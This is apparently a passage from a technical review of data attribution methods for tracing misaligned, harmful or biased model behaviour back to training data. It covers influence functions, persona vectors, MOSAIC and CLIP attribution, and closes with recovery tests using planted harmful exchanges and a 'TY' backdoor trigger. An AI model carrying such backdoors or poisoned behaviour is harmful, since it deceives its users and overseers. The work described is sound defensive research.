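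Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, measured how much the harmless tokens interfere. They planted 97 harmful exchanges among about 41,700 others, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the mixture, and tried to recover the 97 by gradient similarity. When the target was the model's own harmful answers, the area under the precision-recall curve was 4.7%, where a perfect ranking scores 100% and a random one about 0.2%. When the target was a small set of training examples that people had confirmed as harmful, the area was 52.0%. This somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the confirmed examples came from the same planted set as those to be found, and an investigator often has no such examples. In a second dataset, Pan and colleagues used the gradients of single words as targets. Words like "and" and "the" scored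 4% to 7%, while words like "poison" and "weapon" scored 13% to 27%.

Filler is much less of a problem with short answers. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues relabelled 150 biographies of female physicians as nurses and hid them among 10,000 ordinary biographies. The model answered with just an occupation, so there was almost no filler, and its own biased answers worked as a target, with an area of 47%.

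The strength of the bias towards shared words depends on the setting. The usual point of comparison is BM25, a search-engine formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) introduced it as a baseline for tracing facts, and Kowal and colleagues cite its success there as evidence that influence methods often amount to matching words. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) found a similar bias in a small language model with a method that does not use the Hessian. The top-ranked samples were those with the most tokens in common with the answer.

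*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro et al., 2026) compared rankings by influence and by similarity on 100,000 documents and 100 prompts. For OLMo2-1B, EK-FAC and BM25 shared 11% of their top 100 documents, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. When the influence method left out curvature, the overlap was 1%. The better approximation agreed more with word matching, which suggests that the overlap is not just an error of crude methods. A document that repeats an answer's words may really make that answer more likely. The scores can then be correct for φ, and the problem is the choice of a φ that measures wording when the investigator cares about malice.

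Surface resemblance can also distort the attribution estimate itself. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented functions that always return a fixed value, then added distractor documents that copied the format of the test question but described an irrelevant function. The distractors reduced TRAK's recall of the true sources to nearly zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. This was partly because the usual cross-entropy gradient for a token with predicted probability p equals (1 − p) times the gradient of its negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. A token that the model has learned to predict confidently therefore contributes almost nothing to the score, even if it states the fact. In one dataset with distractors, using log-odds gradients and keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document raised the recall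 of gradient similarity from 0.01 to 1.00. The answers were single tokens, so the gain may be smaller for paragraphs of advice. BM25, which matches shared words, did well throughout because the function names were unique.

Using the difference between two answers as the target removes much of the bias. The sentences in each of Dai and colleagues' pairs differ by about one word, so the gradients of the shared words largely cancel in the margin. Dai and colleagues excluded training sentences that directly showed the construction under study, then took the 60,000 most influential of the rest. The word similarity of these sentences was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of random sentences matched for length and word frequency. Removing them still hurt the model's grammar more than removing the random sentences did. Sindlinger and colleagues similarly found that influential examples are relevant on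 average but do not always have the property under study.

### Many answers weighted by a judge

For open-ended advice there is no ready-made pair of sentences, but the model can supply the contrast itself. Let r(y) be the judge's alignment score for an answer y. If the model samples its answers, the expected score changes smoothly with the weights, because the probability of each answer does. A target that rises with misbehaviour is

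φ(θ) = −Σ_y p(y | x) r(y).

The judge's score of a given text does not depend on θ, so only the probabilities contribute to the gradient:

∇φ = −Σ_y p(y | x) r(y) ∇log p(y | x).

This is an average over answers, so an investigator can estimate it by sampling a few. No gradient has to pass through the judge. Subtracting the prompt's mean score from every r(y) makes the estimate from a small sample much less noisy, and it leaves the true average unchanged because the probabilities always sum to one. Reinforcement learning uses the same technique, and Paulo and colleagues describe their version as similar to the loss in GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models on rewards.

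Suppose the model gives three answers to one prompt and the judge scores them 1, 8 and 9 for alignment. The mean is 6, and the differences from it are −5, +2 and +3. A target for misbehaviour needs the opposite signs, so with g₁, g₂ and g₃ for the gradients of the three log-probabilities,

∇φ ∝ 5g₁ − 2g₂ − 3g₃.

The weights add up to zero, so a component c that all three gradients share, because the answers are all in English and offer advice about the same job, cancels out (5c − 2c − 3c = 0). The remaining gradient reflects how the bad answer differs from the two good ones.

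If the three scores had all been 1, or all been 9, every weight would be zero and the prompt would contribute nothing. This is a serious weakness when the behaviour is very consistent, because prompts that the model answers terribly every time are ignored. It probably had little effect on Paulo and colleagues' results, because about 45% of their model's answers were misaligned, so many prompts must have produced both good and bad answers. For a more consistent behaviour, the investigator could contrast the bad answers with those the model gave before fine-tuning, which turns the target into a margin like the one Dai and colleagues used.

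Paulo and colleagues built their target from the fine-tuned model's answers to their 44 test questions, with Qwen 3 32B as the judge. The score is an average of the digits 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, so it captures smaller differences than a single digit would. They use the threshold of 3 only to report the misalignment rate, not to compute the target.

The resulting rankings look sensible but are not easy to explain. One of the ten highest-ranked examples of career advice tells a digital strategist with a year's experience to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. One of the ten lowest-ranked recommends an introductory Scrum course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience, which is poor advice but not malicious. Influence correlated moderately with how wrong and how overconfident an example was. Selecting examples by those two properties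 changed the retrained models less than selecting by influence did, so the properties do not explain the whole ranking.

### A direction in the activations

Kowal and colleagues instead define the behaviour as a direction in the model's activations. An investigator can compute this direction, a concept vector v, by averaging one layer's activations over answers that show a trait and subtracting the average over answers that do not. Chen and colleagues published such vectors for several character traits in 2025, calling them persona vectors. Kowal and colleagues used the ones for evil and sycophancy, at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B.

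Their method, Concept Influence, takes as its target the strength of the trait in the activations a(x, θ) on a test input x:

φ(θ) = v · a(x, θ).

Write J(x) for the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters. The chain rule gives ∇φ = J(x)ᵀv, and the influence score of a training example z becomes

−vᵀ J(x) H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Kowal and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign that appears in their ordinary influence function. Using the formula as printed would reverse the ranking. With the sign restored, a positive score means that the example strengthens the trait.

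A test input is still necessary. Kowal and colleagues had an LLM judge rank the fine-tuned model's own answers by how strongly they showed the trait. They then used the gradient from the top answer or the average over the top five, and the choice made little difference. The wording of those answers affects J(x), but the method no longer looks for training examples that would make that wording more probable. It also ignores changes to layers above the chosen one, because they cannot affect the chosen layer's activations.

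When asked how to get revenge on someone, a model fine-tuned on misaligned opinions recommended violence in an answer that also touched on identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Kowal and colleagues used both targets to see which kinds of training data influenced this answer. They grouped the examples by the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a few mostly interpretable features. For the ordinary influence function, the top features concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. For Concept Influence, they concerned historical oppression, criminality and conspiracy theories, and nearly all of their influence came from the misaligned half of the data. The top feature also scored almost 2,000 times higher under Concept Influence, but that ratio means little because the two targets are in different units.

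This comparison uses a single prompt and probably favours Concept Influence, because the ordinary influence function used only the answers that the judge had ranked worst, with no good answers to cancel out the vocabulary that good and bad answers share. Kowal and colleagues found that Concept Influence did better than this baseline when they retrained on filtered data, but they did not compare it with a judge-weighted contrast like that of Paulo and colleagues. Some of Concept Influence's advantage may come from the contrast built into a concept vector rather than from the use of activations.

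### Two faster versions

Kowal and colleagues also show how two simpler methods follow from Concept Influence if one discards parts of it. For the parameters that can affect the chosen layer, the chain rule splits the training gradient into J(z)ᵀ∇ₐL(z), where ∇ₐL(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. Replacing the curvature with the identity matrix then gives

−vᵀ J(x) J(z)ᵀ ∇ₐL(z).

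This discards the resistance of the other training data, just as gradient similarity does. Next, they replace the product J(x)J(z)ᵀ with the identity, which leaves

−vᵀ ∇ₐL(z).

This step removes the test input and loses the most information. The product J(x)J(z)ᵀ describes how much a change that training makes on z carries over to x. Omitting it means assuming that an example affects the trait on every other prompt exactly as it does on its own.

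The vector −∇ₐL(z) points towards activations that would make the training answer more likely. Kowal and colleagues replace it with the difference between the activations on the training answer y and those on the model's own answer y′ to the same prompt:

Projection Difference = v · [a(prompt, y) − a(prompt, y′)].

Chen and colleagues had already used this score to screen fine-tuning data with persona vectors. It needs no gradients, but the model has to write an answer to every training prompt. Vector Filter drops the model's own answer as well:

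Vector Filter = v · a(prompt, y).

A score computed without the model's own answer doesn't distinguish a trait the example would add from one the model already shows. Suppose one training answer has a projection of 3.0 on the malice vector and the model's own answer has 2.9, while a second training answer has 2.0 and the model's own has 0.5. Vector Filter ranks the first example higher. Projection Difference subtracts the model's projection, giving 0.1 and 1.5, and ranks the second higher. This ranking is more plausible because the first example would teach the model almost nothing new.

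The derivation explains what the quick methods have in common with Concept Influence, but it does not bound the error of any step. An activation difference need not be parallel to a gradient, and J(x)J(z)ᵀ is not generally close to an identity matrix. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the shortcuts work.

Their speed is not in doubt. Kowal and colleagues timed all four methods on 1,000 examples of misaligned opinions:

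| Method | What it leaves out | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | nothing further | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | the probability of particular answers | 1,170 s |
| Projection Difference | also curvature, test inputs and gradients | 142 s |
| Vector Filter | also the model's own answers | 57 s |

The times for the first two methods do not include estimating the curvature, so the real gap is wider. At these rates, Vector Filter would score a million examples in about 16 hours. Concept Influence saves no time over an ordinary influence function, because it changes only the gradient on the test side.

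The scores fell into two groups. The three methods that use the vector, Concept Influence, Projection Difference and Vector Filter, nearly always correlated better with one another than the two quick methods, Projection Difference and Vector Filter, did with the influence function. The two gradient-based methods, Concept Influence and the influence function, correlated at 0.37 to 0.45, except on the medical data. Kowal and colleagues conclude that the groups measure different notions of influence. The quick methods measure how strongly an example displays the trait, while the gradient-based methods estimate the effect of training on it. Paulo and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between scores from the same model trained with different seeds, so the choice of target seems to matter more than the randomness of training.

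Kowal and colleagues advise that the quick methods suit cases where the training data resemble the situations in which the model misbehaves, and that gradients are safer where they do not. This fits the fact that the quick methods omit J(x)J(z)ᵀ. In retraining tests, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on wrong answers to maths problems, which look nothing like malice, but it gave the best overall result on the ordinary conversations in the OpenAssistant dataset.

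Both quick methods can run on the model as it was before fine-tuning, so a developer can screen a dataset without training on it. This assumes that the vector represents the same trait before and after fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona directions formed early in pretraining and still induced the trait when added to the post-trained model's activations, which offers some support for this assumption.

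### Vectors for other behaviours

Many unwanted behaviours have no ready-made persona vector. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri build a vector from the behaviour itself. They studied OLMo 2 7B, which learned during preference training to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. They collected 150 prompts that the earlier checkpoint refused and the later one obeyed. They ran both answers through the earlier checkpoint, subtracted the refusal's average activations from those of the compliant answer, and averaged the differences over all the prompts. They represented each training pair the same way, as the accepted answer minus the rejected one, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to the behaviour vector.

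Before relying on the vector, they also tested it by adding it to the earlier checkpoint's activations. The model then complied with harmful requests, but only when the formatting instruction was present. A vector for general harmfulness would have had a broader effect. Once the vector existed, scoring the 378,000 pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for an LLM judge.

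*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also uses activations, but its target is again a single bad answer. It represents each example by the activations at the last token of the prompt, joined to the loss gradient with respect to the activations at the first token of the answer. On Llama-2-7B with planted harmful data, 99.6% of the top 100 examples were harmful, compared with 5.6% for influence functions. This shows that activations are very good at recognising harmful requests, but it is weaker evidence about influence, because the planted examples resembled the test prompts and any method that recognises a harmful request would find them.

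*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses a more complex target, a readable rule fitted to predict refusals from sparse-autoencoder features. It then estimates how each fine-tuning example would change that rule.

### Choosing a target

If the misbehaviour is a short, fixed output, such as a wrong occupation or a slur, its log-probability is an adequate target, and its log-probability margin over the acceptable output is a better one. For behaviour that takes many forms, the judge-weighted target makes the fewest assumptions, provided that the model sometimes behaves well on the same prompts. A concept vector is a good choice when steering with it produces the behaviour and little else. Projection Difference is then a reasonable first pass over a large dataset, and a gradient-based score can be used on the top-ranked examples. Having an LLM judge read the training data is also worth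 trying. In a test with planted misaligned examples, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* found that this beat every other method, with probes second.

The prompts should vary but all show the same behaviour. Pan and colleagues recovered more of the planted examples as they added confirmed harmful examples to the target. A target can also be too broad. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) used a wide collection of safety refusals as its target on OLMo2-7B and rewrote the training answers selected by their scores. The model became safer but also refused harmless requests, probably because the target mixed several kinds of refusal.

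Some prompts have to be held out when building the target. Otherwise, the ranking may capture only the quirks of the questions used. Dai and colleagues split their sentence pairs before computing any scores. Xiao and Aranguri built their vector from machine-written prompts and tested it on 120 from real users. Paulo and colleagues show that rankings built from 22 of their 44 questions were about as good as rankings built from all 44, but they evaluated on the full set, including those 22. Their better evidence is that rankings built from only one of three groups of questions (safety, everyday advice or the model's worldview) also predicted misbehaviour on the other two.

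Held-out prompts do not protect against a biased judge. If the judge marks down blunt answers, the weights will favour training examples that teach bluntness, and removing those examples will raise the same judge's scores on new prompts too. Paulo and colleagues used Qwen 3 32B both to build the target and to evaluate the retrained models. Its scores correlated at about 0.9 with those of GPT-4.1-mini, which makes a quirk of one model unlikely, but two language models can share a bias that people do not have. The link between influence and overconfidence could be a property of emergent misalignment, or it could come partly from the judge's bias. To find out, an investigator would need people to rate a sample of answers from before and after retraining, without knowing which model wrote them.

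All of these experiments used text models, and Kowal and colleagues leave the extension of Concept Influence to images for future work.

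## Computing influence in models that take images

The influence formula requires only a differentiable loss, so it applies to a training example made of a picture, a question and an answer just as it does to a passage of text. But the picture changes what goes into the score, because image tokens far outnumber text tokens. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, which introduced the MOSAIC method in October 2026, reports that image tokens make up about 78% of a sequence containing a chest X-ray and its report, and about 93% of one containing a photograph and its caption.

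The dot product between the gradients of two captioned photographs is a sum over pairs of positions, one from each example. About 86% of these pairs match two image patches, and only about 0.5% match two words. The image positions have gradients even though the loss counts only the words of the answer, because attention passes information from the image positions to those words in every layer except the last.

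Influence scores for fine-tuning examples may leave out much of what determines how the model processes images. A frozen image encoder was usually trained on a separate collection of captioned images, with its own loss, and a ranking of the fine-tuning examples cannot include those images. If the model mistakes a phone for a gun because of the encoder's pretraining, the ranking cannot show the cause.

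An ordinary influence score also does not distinguish between the parts of a picture. If a high-scoring example shows a man in a jacket outside a shop, we cannot tell from the score whether the influence came from the man's face, the jacket or the shop.

### Contrastive encoders

Many vision-language models take their encoder from CLIP or a similar system. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together to give matching images and texts similar vectors. In 2023, Park and colleagues applied TRAK to CLIP to find the training pairs responsible for a particular association between an image and a caption.

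CLIP's loss does not fit the standard influence formula. For a batch of captioned images, let Sₖⱼ be the similarity of text k to image j. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities,

pₖⱼ = exp(Sₖⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(Sₖᵢ),

and training lowers −log pₖₖ, which raises the probability of each text's own image. The other half of the loss swaps images and texts. The influence function assumes that each example has a loss term of its own, whose weight can change while everything else stays fixed. Here image n also appears in the denominator of every other text's probability, as a wrong answer, or negative. Deleting the two terms that belong to pair n would leave the pair in the batch as a negative for all the others.

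*Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) separates a pair's positive and negative roles in a method called the Extended Influence Function for Contrastive Loss (ECIF). For the positive role, ECIF puts extra weight on the pair's own two loss terms, as usual. For the negative role, it multiplies exp(Sₖₙ) by a factor ζ in every other text's denominator. Setting ζ = 1 gives the original loss, and setting ζ = 0 removes the negative. The derivative of text k's loss with respect to ζ at ζ = 1 is the probability pₖₙ, so removing the negative lowers that loss by roughly pₖₙ. The gradient of the sum of these probabilities then replaces ∇L(z).

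Suppose a batch contains a spaniel, a terrier and a bicycle, and the text "a spaniel" gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02. Removing the terrier lowers this text's loss by an estimated 0.28, and the exact figure is 0.33. For the bicycle, both figures are 0.02. The terrier matters more because the model nearly confuses it with the spaniel. The published formula inverts the fraction, as 1/pₖₙ, which would give 3.6 for the terrier and 50 for the bicycle. An investigator who coded it as printed would give the most weight to the negatives that matter least and would also reverse the sign of their gradient.

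A pair's effect as a negative example also depends on which other pairs share its batch. Developers normally reshuffle the batches on each pass through the data, so a score computed for one arrangement captures only part of the pair's effect during training.

To test whether ECIF can detect mislabelled data, its developers mislabelled 10% to 30% of the photographs in small datasets, then fine-tuned a CLIP model on them with LoRA. The eight image-label pairs that ECIF scored as most harmful were all mislabelled. With a fifth of the labels wrong, eight random picks would all be mislabelled about three times in a million. But the developers present this result only as a few pictures and don't report how many mislabelled pairs the ranking missed.

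Tests of ECIF that deleted data and retrained the model gave mixed results. On a set of food photographs, there was no clear difference in accuracy between removing the tenth of the data that ECIF rated most valuable (84.80%), the tenth it rated most harmful (84.83%) and a random tenth (84.93%). On animal photographs with about 6% naturally occurring label errors, removing the examples ECIF rated harmful gave accuracy more than 10 points higher than removing random examples.

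Ki and Chung (2026), in *INFCLIP*, avoid gradients altogether so that they can score millions of pairs. They start from the inner product of two gradients, one for how well training pair i matches and one for how well a target pair t matches. They then replace the expensive part, the product of the encoders' derivative matrices, with the similarity of the pairs' vectors. Kowal and colleagues' quick methods replaced a product of this kind with the identity matrix, so Ki and Chung at least keep a record of how alike the two pairs are. One of the four resulting terms is proportional to

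pᵢᵢ pₜₜ (fᵢ · fₜ)(ḡᵢ · ḡₜ),

where f is an image vector and ḡ is a text vector minus the average text vector that the model expects for that image. The product is large when the training caption fits its picture, the picture resembles the target, and the two captions depart from the expected ones in the same direction.

A finished CLIP model gives most correct pairs a probability near 1, which shrinks ḡ almost to zero, so Ki and Chung soften the softmax before scoring. Scoring a dataset of about 3 million pairs takes less than a minute. When they removed the top-scoring 10% and trained a new CLIP model, its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell from 16.37% to 9.17%. Random removal left it at 15.04%. The drop is a real effect of the data, but its size is less surprising than it looks, because the targets were ImageNet's own classes and the deletion therefore removed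 pictures of the things being tested.

Ki and Chung look for bad captions by using the training set as its own target and adding up each pair's scores with its ten closest neighbours. When they shuffled the captions of 10% of the pairs, inspecting the lowest-scoring pairs first found the shuffled captions sooner than ranking by image-text similarity alone. A correct but unusual pair may also score low because it has few close neighbours, and Ki and Chung warn that the score may undervalue subjects the scoring model represents poorly. The vectors come from a separate pretrained CLIP model, so the score describes the dataset and not the training history of a model under investigation. Ki and Chung call the score "influence-inspired" for that reason, although high scores tend to coincide with high TracIn scores.

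ECIF's mislabelling test and InfCLIP's shuffling test both concern image-text mismatch rather than misaligned behaviour. Encoders like CLIP do not generate answers, so they produce no harmful ones that could be traced to training data.

### Scoring data for models that write answers

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) said that it was still challenging to extend data attribution from image classifiers to generative multimodal models. Work on choosing training data shows that the influence scores themselves can be computed. In *ICONS*, Wu, Xia and colleagues (2025) scored the 665,000 examples used to teach LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, to answer questions about pictures.

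They first fine-tuned the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the data, so that the gradients would come from a model that could already follow such instructions. They then computed gradients for every training example and for validation examples from ten benchmarks, reduced their dimension by random projection, and measured the cosine similarity between training and validation gradients, a method called gradient similarity. A model trained on the selected 20% of examples kept 98.6% of the performance of a model trained on all the data, compared with 95.8% for a random 20%. Selecting examples by the similarity of their final-layer activations did slightly worse than random, at 95.2%.

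The raw scores were not comparable across benchmarks. Their spread was more than six times as wide for one benchmark as for another, and their average was positive for some and negative for others. Adding up the scores gave the most weight to the benchmarks with the widest spread, and the resulting selection kept only 96.4% of full performance. Wu and colleagues instead gave each training example one vote for every benchmark on which it scored in the top 20%. An investigator who wants one ranking for several unwanted behaviours would face the same problem, since a φ for slurs and a φ for invented objects may be on different scales.

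ICONS measures usefulness, because its φ rises when the model gives the benchmark's correct answers. The benchmark closest to misbehaviour was POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture. A model trained on the selected subset scored 87.5, compared with 86.4 for the full data and 84.7 for the random subset. To trace a harmful answer, an investigator would replace the correct answers with one of the targets for unwanted behaviour. This would still take a lot of computation. *OnceSelect* (2026) describes it as prohibitive to recompute the gradient for every example in a very large pool for each new training configuration.

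### MOSAIC: splitting a score into features and patches

MOSAIC is meant to show which part of a training image accounts for the image's influence. It was tested on Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-4-E2B, models of roughly 2 billion parameters from two families. Each was fine-tuned with LoRA on three tasks: captioning photographs taken by blind people (VizWiz), classifying findings on chest X-rays (CheXpert), and answering questions about everyday scenes (GQA).

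They then froze the model and trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one layer, slightly past the middle. The autoencoder uses the same dictionary of 8,192 features for both words and image patches, with at most 128 features active at each position. A feature for bottles can therefore be active both at the word "bottle" and at the patches that show one.

Nothing in an ordinary autoencoder makes that happen, so MOSAIC adds penalties during training. It first groups neighbouring patches into regions, using distance and the attention between patches. For each feature j and region m it computes eⱼₘ, the square root of the share of the region's patches where the feature is active. One penalty grows with the sum of these values, and another with

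Σⱼ (Σₘ eⱼₘ)².

A feature that fills one region adds 1 to this second sum, and a feature that fills four regions adds 16. Four separate features that fill one region each add a total of 4, so training favours features that fill a single region.

A further objective in MOSAIC links each phrase to the region of the picture to which the frozen model attends most. It trains the phrase's features to resemble that region's features more than those of other regions in the picture. Attention is only a rough guide to which region a phrase describes, and its errors carry over into the features. Another penalty discourages features from being active together, because any division of credit between two features that always occur together would be arbitrary.

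The autoencoder's reconstruction then replaces the original activations, and the influence calculation covers only the layers above it, about 600 million parameters. The image encoder, the projector and the lower language layers are therefore outside the score, whether or not fine-tuning changed them. MOSAIC uses EK-FAC for the curvature. Let P be the influence score of a training example for one answer, and rₜⱼ the activation of feature j at position t of that example. The contribution of the feature at that position is

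rₜⱼ · ∂P/∂rₜⱼ.

A feature's contribution at a position is its activation there multiplied by the derivative of the score with respect to that activation. The derivative measures how much the score would rise if the feature were slightly more active. With an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.3, the contribution is 0.6. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* writes the product with a minus sign because it uses the loss on the answer, which falls as the answer becomes more likely. Summing the contributions over all positions gives the feature's total contribution, and summing them over a phrase or an image region gives the contribution of those words or patches.

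Each share is a linear estimate of how much the score would change if the feature's activation were set to zero. If the score grew with the square of the activation, the share would be twice the true change. The shares therefore need not add up to the example's score. They locate the influence in the training image, so MOSAIC separately ranks the features active in the new image to find what mattered there.

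For a photograph of a medicine bottle, the most influential training examples showed cough medicine and similar containers, and the leading features responded to medicine, bottles and the wooden surface beneath. For a question about what a man was wearing, the top three training examples all had the answer "jeans", which simple word matching might also have found. One X-ray case is harder to explain by word matching. The most influential example for a prediction of edema, or fluid in the lungs, came from a question about a different finding, but its report described congestion of the blood vessels, which is closely related to edema.

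MOSAIC ranks examples by the absolute value of their scores, so examples that suppress an answer can appear beside examples that promote it. An investigator deciding which examples to delete would need the signed scores.

The penalties made the features more local. On GQA with Qwen, a typical feature covered 12% of the picture, compared with 69% for a plain autoencoder. Inserting the autoencoder at the chosen layer changed task performance little. With Gemma on GQA, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 58.7% when it was inserted at layer 19. Inserting it at layer 12 instead lowered accuracy to 33.2%, below the 40.2% of the model before fine-tuning, so influence scores computed there would have described a badly damaged model.

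The large number of image tokens was less of a problem than it might seem. MOSAIC's developers tried giving words and patches equal total weight in the curvature. As the weights became more equal, removing the 200 top-ranked features harmed caption quality less, which means the ranking had become worse at finding features that matter. Balancing words and patches after the curvature step barely changed the ranking of examples (correlation 0.994). Images and words used many of the same features in similar proportions, so there was no separate image direction whose weight could be reduced.

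### Removing features

MOSAIC tests its feature rankings by adding up each feature's influence over the selected training examples, removing the top features from the model's activations, and counting how many answers change. On GQA with Gemma, removing the top 256 features changed 38.3% of answers, while removing the 256 most strongly active features changed 8.3%. Keeping only the top 64 features by influence preserved the original answer in 75.0% of cases, compared with 48.3% for the 64 most strongly active. The pattern was similar across the other tasks and models.

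MOSAIC's influence ranking starts from the gradient of the answer, whereas the rankings it beat (by activation, by frequency and at random) use no information about the answer. Ranking features by their direct effect on the answer, using no training data, might work as well. Without that comparison, the test shows that MOSAIC finds features the answer depends on, but not that the training examples helped to find them. The ranking of training examples is also untested, since nobody removed any examples and retrained the model.

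### A curvature estimate that changed nothing

MOSAIC tried several curvature estimates before choosing EK-FAC. One attempt used the true Hessian with conjugate gradients, an iterative solver that assumes positive curvature in every direction. The fine-tuned model had many directions of negative curvature, so the solver kept stopping early. The largest influence score was 0.19 with a limit of 10 iterations, 0.35 with 40 and 3.31 with 160. The top-ten lists at 10 and 160 iterations had no training example in common, although a single run would have produced a list that looked normal.

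The Gauss-Newton matrix removes the negative curvature, but the solver's error still did not fall reliably, even with heavy damping. They then tried the empirical Fisher matrix, which averages the outer products of m training gradients:

F = (1/m) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ.

F is computed with gradients from the real training answers instead of answers sampled from the model. With m = 32, F passed every numerical check. The solver's relative error was about one in a million, the system was well conditioned, and rankings built from separate sets of 32 examples correlated at 0.993.

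Even so, F had almost no effect. The cosine between the answer's gradient before and after the curvature step was 0.987, so the step barely changed its direction. 32 gradients span at most 32 directions in a space of about 600 million. In every other direction F is zero, and (F + λI)⁻¹ only divides by λ. The training gradients were also nearly perpendicular to one another, with an average cosine of −0.002, so a few of them covered very little of the answer's gradient. Nearly all of that gradient was therefore divided by the same factor, and the result was essentially a ranking by gradient similarity. Damping of 100 had much the same effect in the two-parameter example.

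This also explains why the separate sets of 32 examples agreed so well. Neither set affected the ranking much, so their agreement was a result of the fault rather than evidence that the ranking was reliable. Doubling the number of examples multiplied the share of the gradient that F covered by only about 1.3, so a somewhat larger sample would not have fixed the fault.

The before-and-after cosine takes little compute, and a value near 1 is a warning sign that the curvature has had no effect. A lower value shows that the curvature changed the result, but not whether the change was correct. For EK-FAC, MOSAIC compares approximate and exact results on problems small enough to write out the full curvature, and reports cosines of 0.997 to 0.9996. It does not report the before-and-after cosine for EK-FAC on the full models, which is the measurement that revealed the problem with the empirical Fisher.

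### Removing the picture

MOSAIC tested how the rankings depend on the picture by removing the image from each test example and computing the influence scores again. The rankings of features stayed similar, with correlations of 0.543 to 0.795 across the six combinations of model and task. The rankings of training examples appeared to reverse, with correlations of −0.797 to −0.564. MOSAIC concludes that the picture mainly changes which training examples support an answer, while the underlying concepts stay more stable.

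The way they chose candidates could produce the negative correlations by itself. Scoring every training example with EK-FAC would have taken too much compute, so for each test example they first selected a pool of candidates by gradient similarity and scored only those. They did this separately with and without the image, and only 2% to 15% of the candidates in the combined pool were in both. The published correlations cover every example in either pool.

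If examples outside a pool count as zero and two pools of equal size share no examples, everything in the first pool has a score with the picture and zero without it, and everything in the second pool has the opposite. The rank correlation is then about −0.86, whatever the order within each pool. Some overlap between the pools brings it closer to zero. The fourth column below gives the correlation expected from the overlap alone, if the order of the shared candidates with the picture were unrelated to their order without it.

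| Task and model | Overlap of pools | Reported correlation, either pool | Expected from overlap alone | Reported correlation, shared candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, Qwen | 0.123 | −0.564 | −0.63 | 0.260 |
| GQA, Gemma | 0.051 | −0.755 | −0.76 | 0.183 |
| VizWiz, Qwen | 0.021 | −0.793 | −0.81 | 0.279 |
| VizWiz, Gemma | 0.052 | −0.774 | −0.75 | −0.063 |
| CheXpert, Qwen | 0.145 | −0.606 | −0.59 | 0.570 |
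| CheXpert, Gemma | 0.026 | −0.797 | −0.80 | 0.850 |

In five of the six cases, the expected and reported values differ by about 0.02 or less. The negative correlations are therefore not evidence that influential examples become uninfluential, or the reverse. Among the candidates that both pools share, the correlation is positive in five cases and close to zero in the sixth, but these shared candidates are few and unlikely to be typical. The appendix to *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* gives a similar interpretation, describing the most consistent effect as a change in which examples the method retrieves.

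Gradient similarity still selects very different candidates once the picture is removed. This is unsurprising on VizWiz, because every example has the same prompt, a request for an accurate caption, so without the photograph only the words of the caption distinguish one test example from another. The feature correlations are not a fair comparison, because they cover a fixed dictionary with no preselection, and features that are active almost everywhere could keep a high rank with or without the picture. Scoring the same random sample of training examples with and without the picture would be a proper test of the picture's effect.

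A model can learn an unwanted answer from the words of an example without using its picture. *VisNec* (2026) argues that visual instruction datasets contain many "pseudo-multimodal" examples that reinforce shortcuts through language. If the same training examples influenced a harmful answer with and without the picture in the prompt, an investigator would have reason to suspect such a shortcut.

None of MOSAIC's three tasks involved harmful, deceptive or biased answers, and its developers list the analysis of hallucination and stronger checks against retraining as future work. They ran the whole calculation on a single GPU, and models of about 2 billion parameters came close to the limits of memory and computing time. The Gemma3-4B model that Gulati and Raval fine-tuned on the faces is about twice that size.

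## Testing an influence ranking by changing the data and retraining

An influence ranking is a set of predictions about training runs that nobody has carried out. Researchers check these predictions in two ways. In a recovery test, they mix examples known to be bad with ordinary ones, train on the mixture, and count how many of the bad examples reach the top of the ranking. In a retraining test, they change the data according to the ranking, train again, and measure the behaviour. A recovery test shows that a method can recognise a certain kind of example, but only a retraining test can show that the top-ranked examples affect the behaviour more than the others do. All the experiments below used only text, although some of the models, such as Gemma3-4B, can also take images.

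### Recovering planted examples

Li and colleagues tested RepT, their method based on activations and activation gradients, only by whether it recovered examples they had planted. Besides the harmful exchanges, they planted a backdoor by adding the letters "TY" to the front of 250 of 5,000 ordinary instructions and changing the sentiment of the answers. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, at least 99.7% of RepT's top 250 examples were planted. Influence functions scored 4% to 6%, and random guessing would give 5%. They also hid 100 false statements, such as that the symbol for silver is Na, among 900 ordinary examples. Between 88% and 98% of RepT's top 100 were false statements, compared with 28% to 43% for influence functions.

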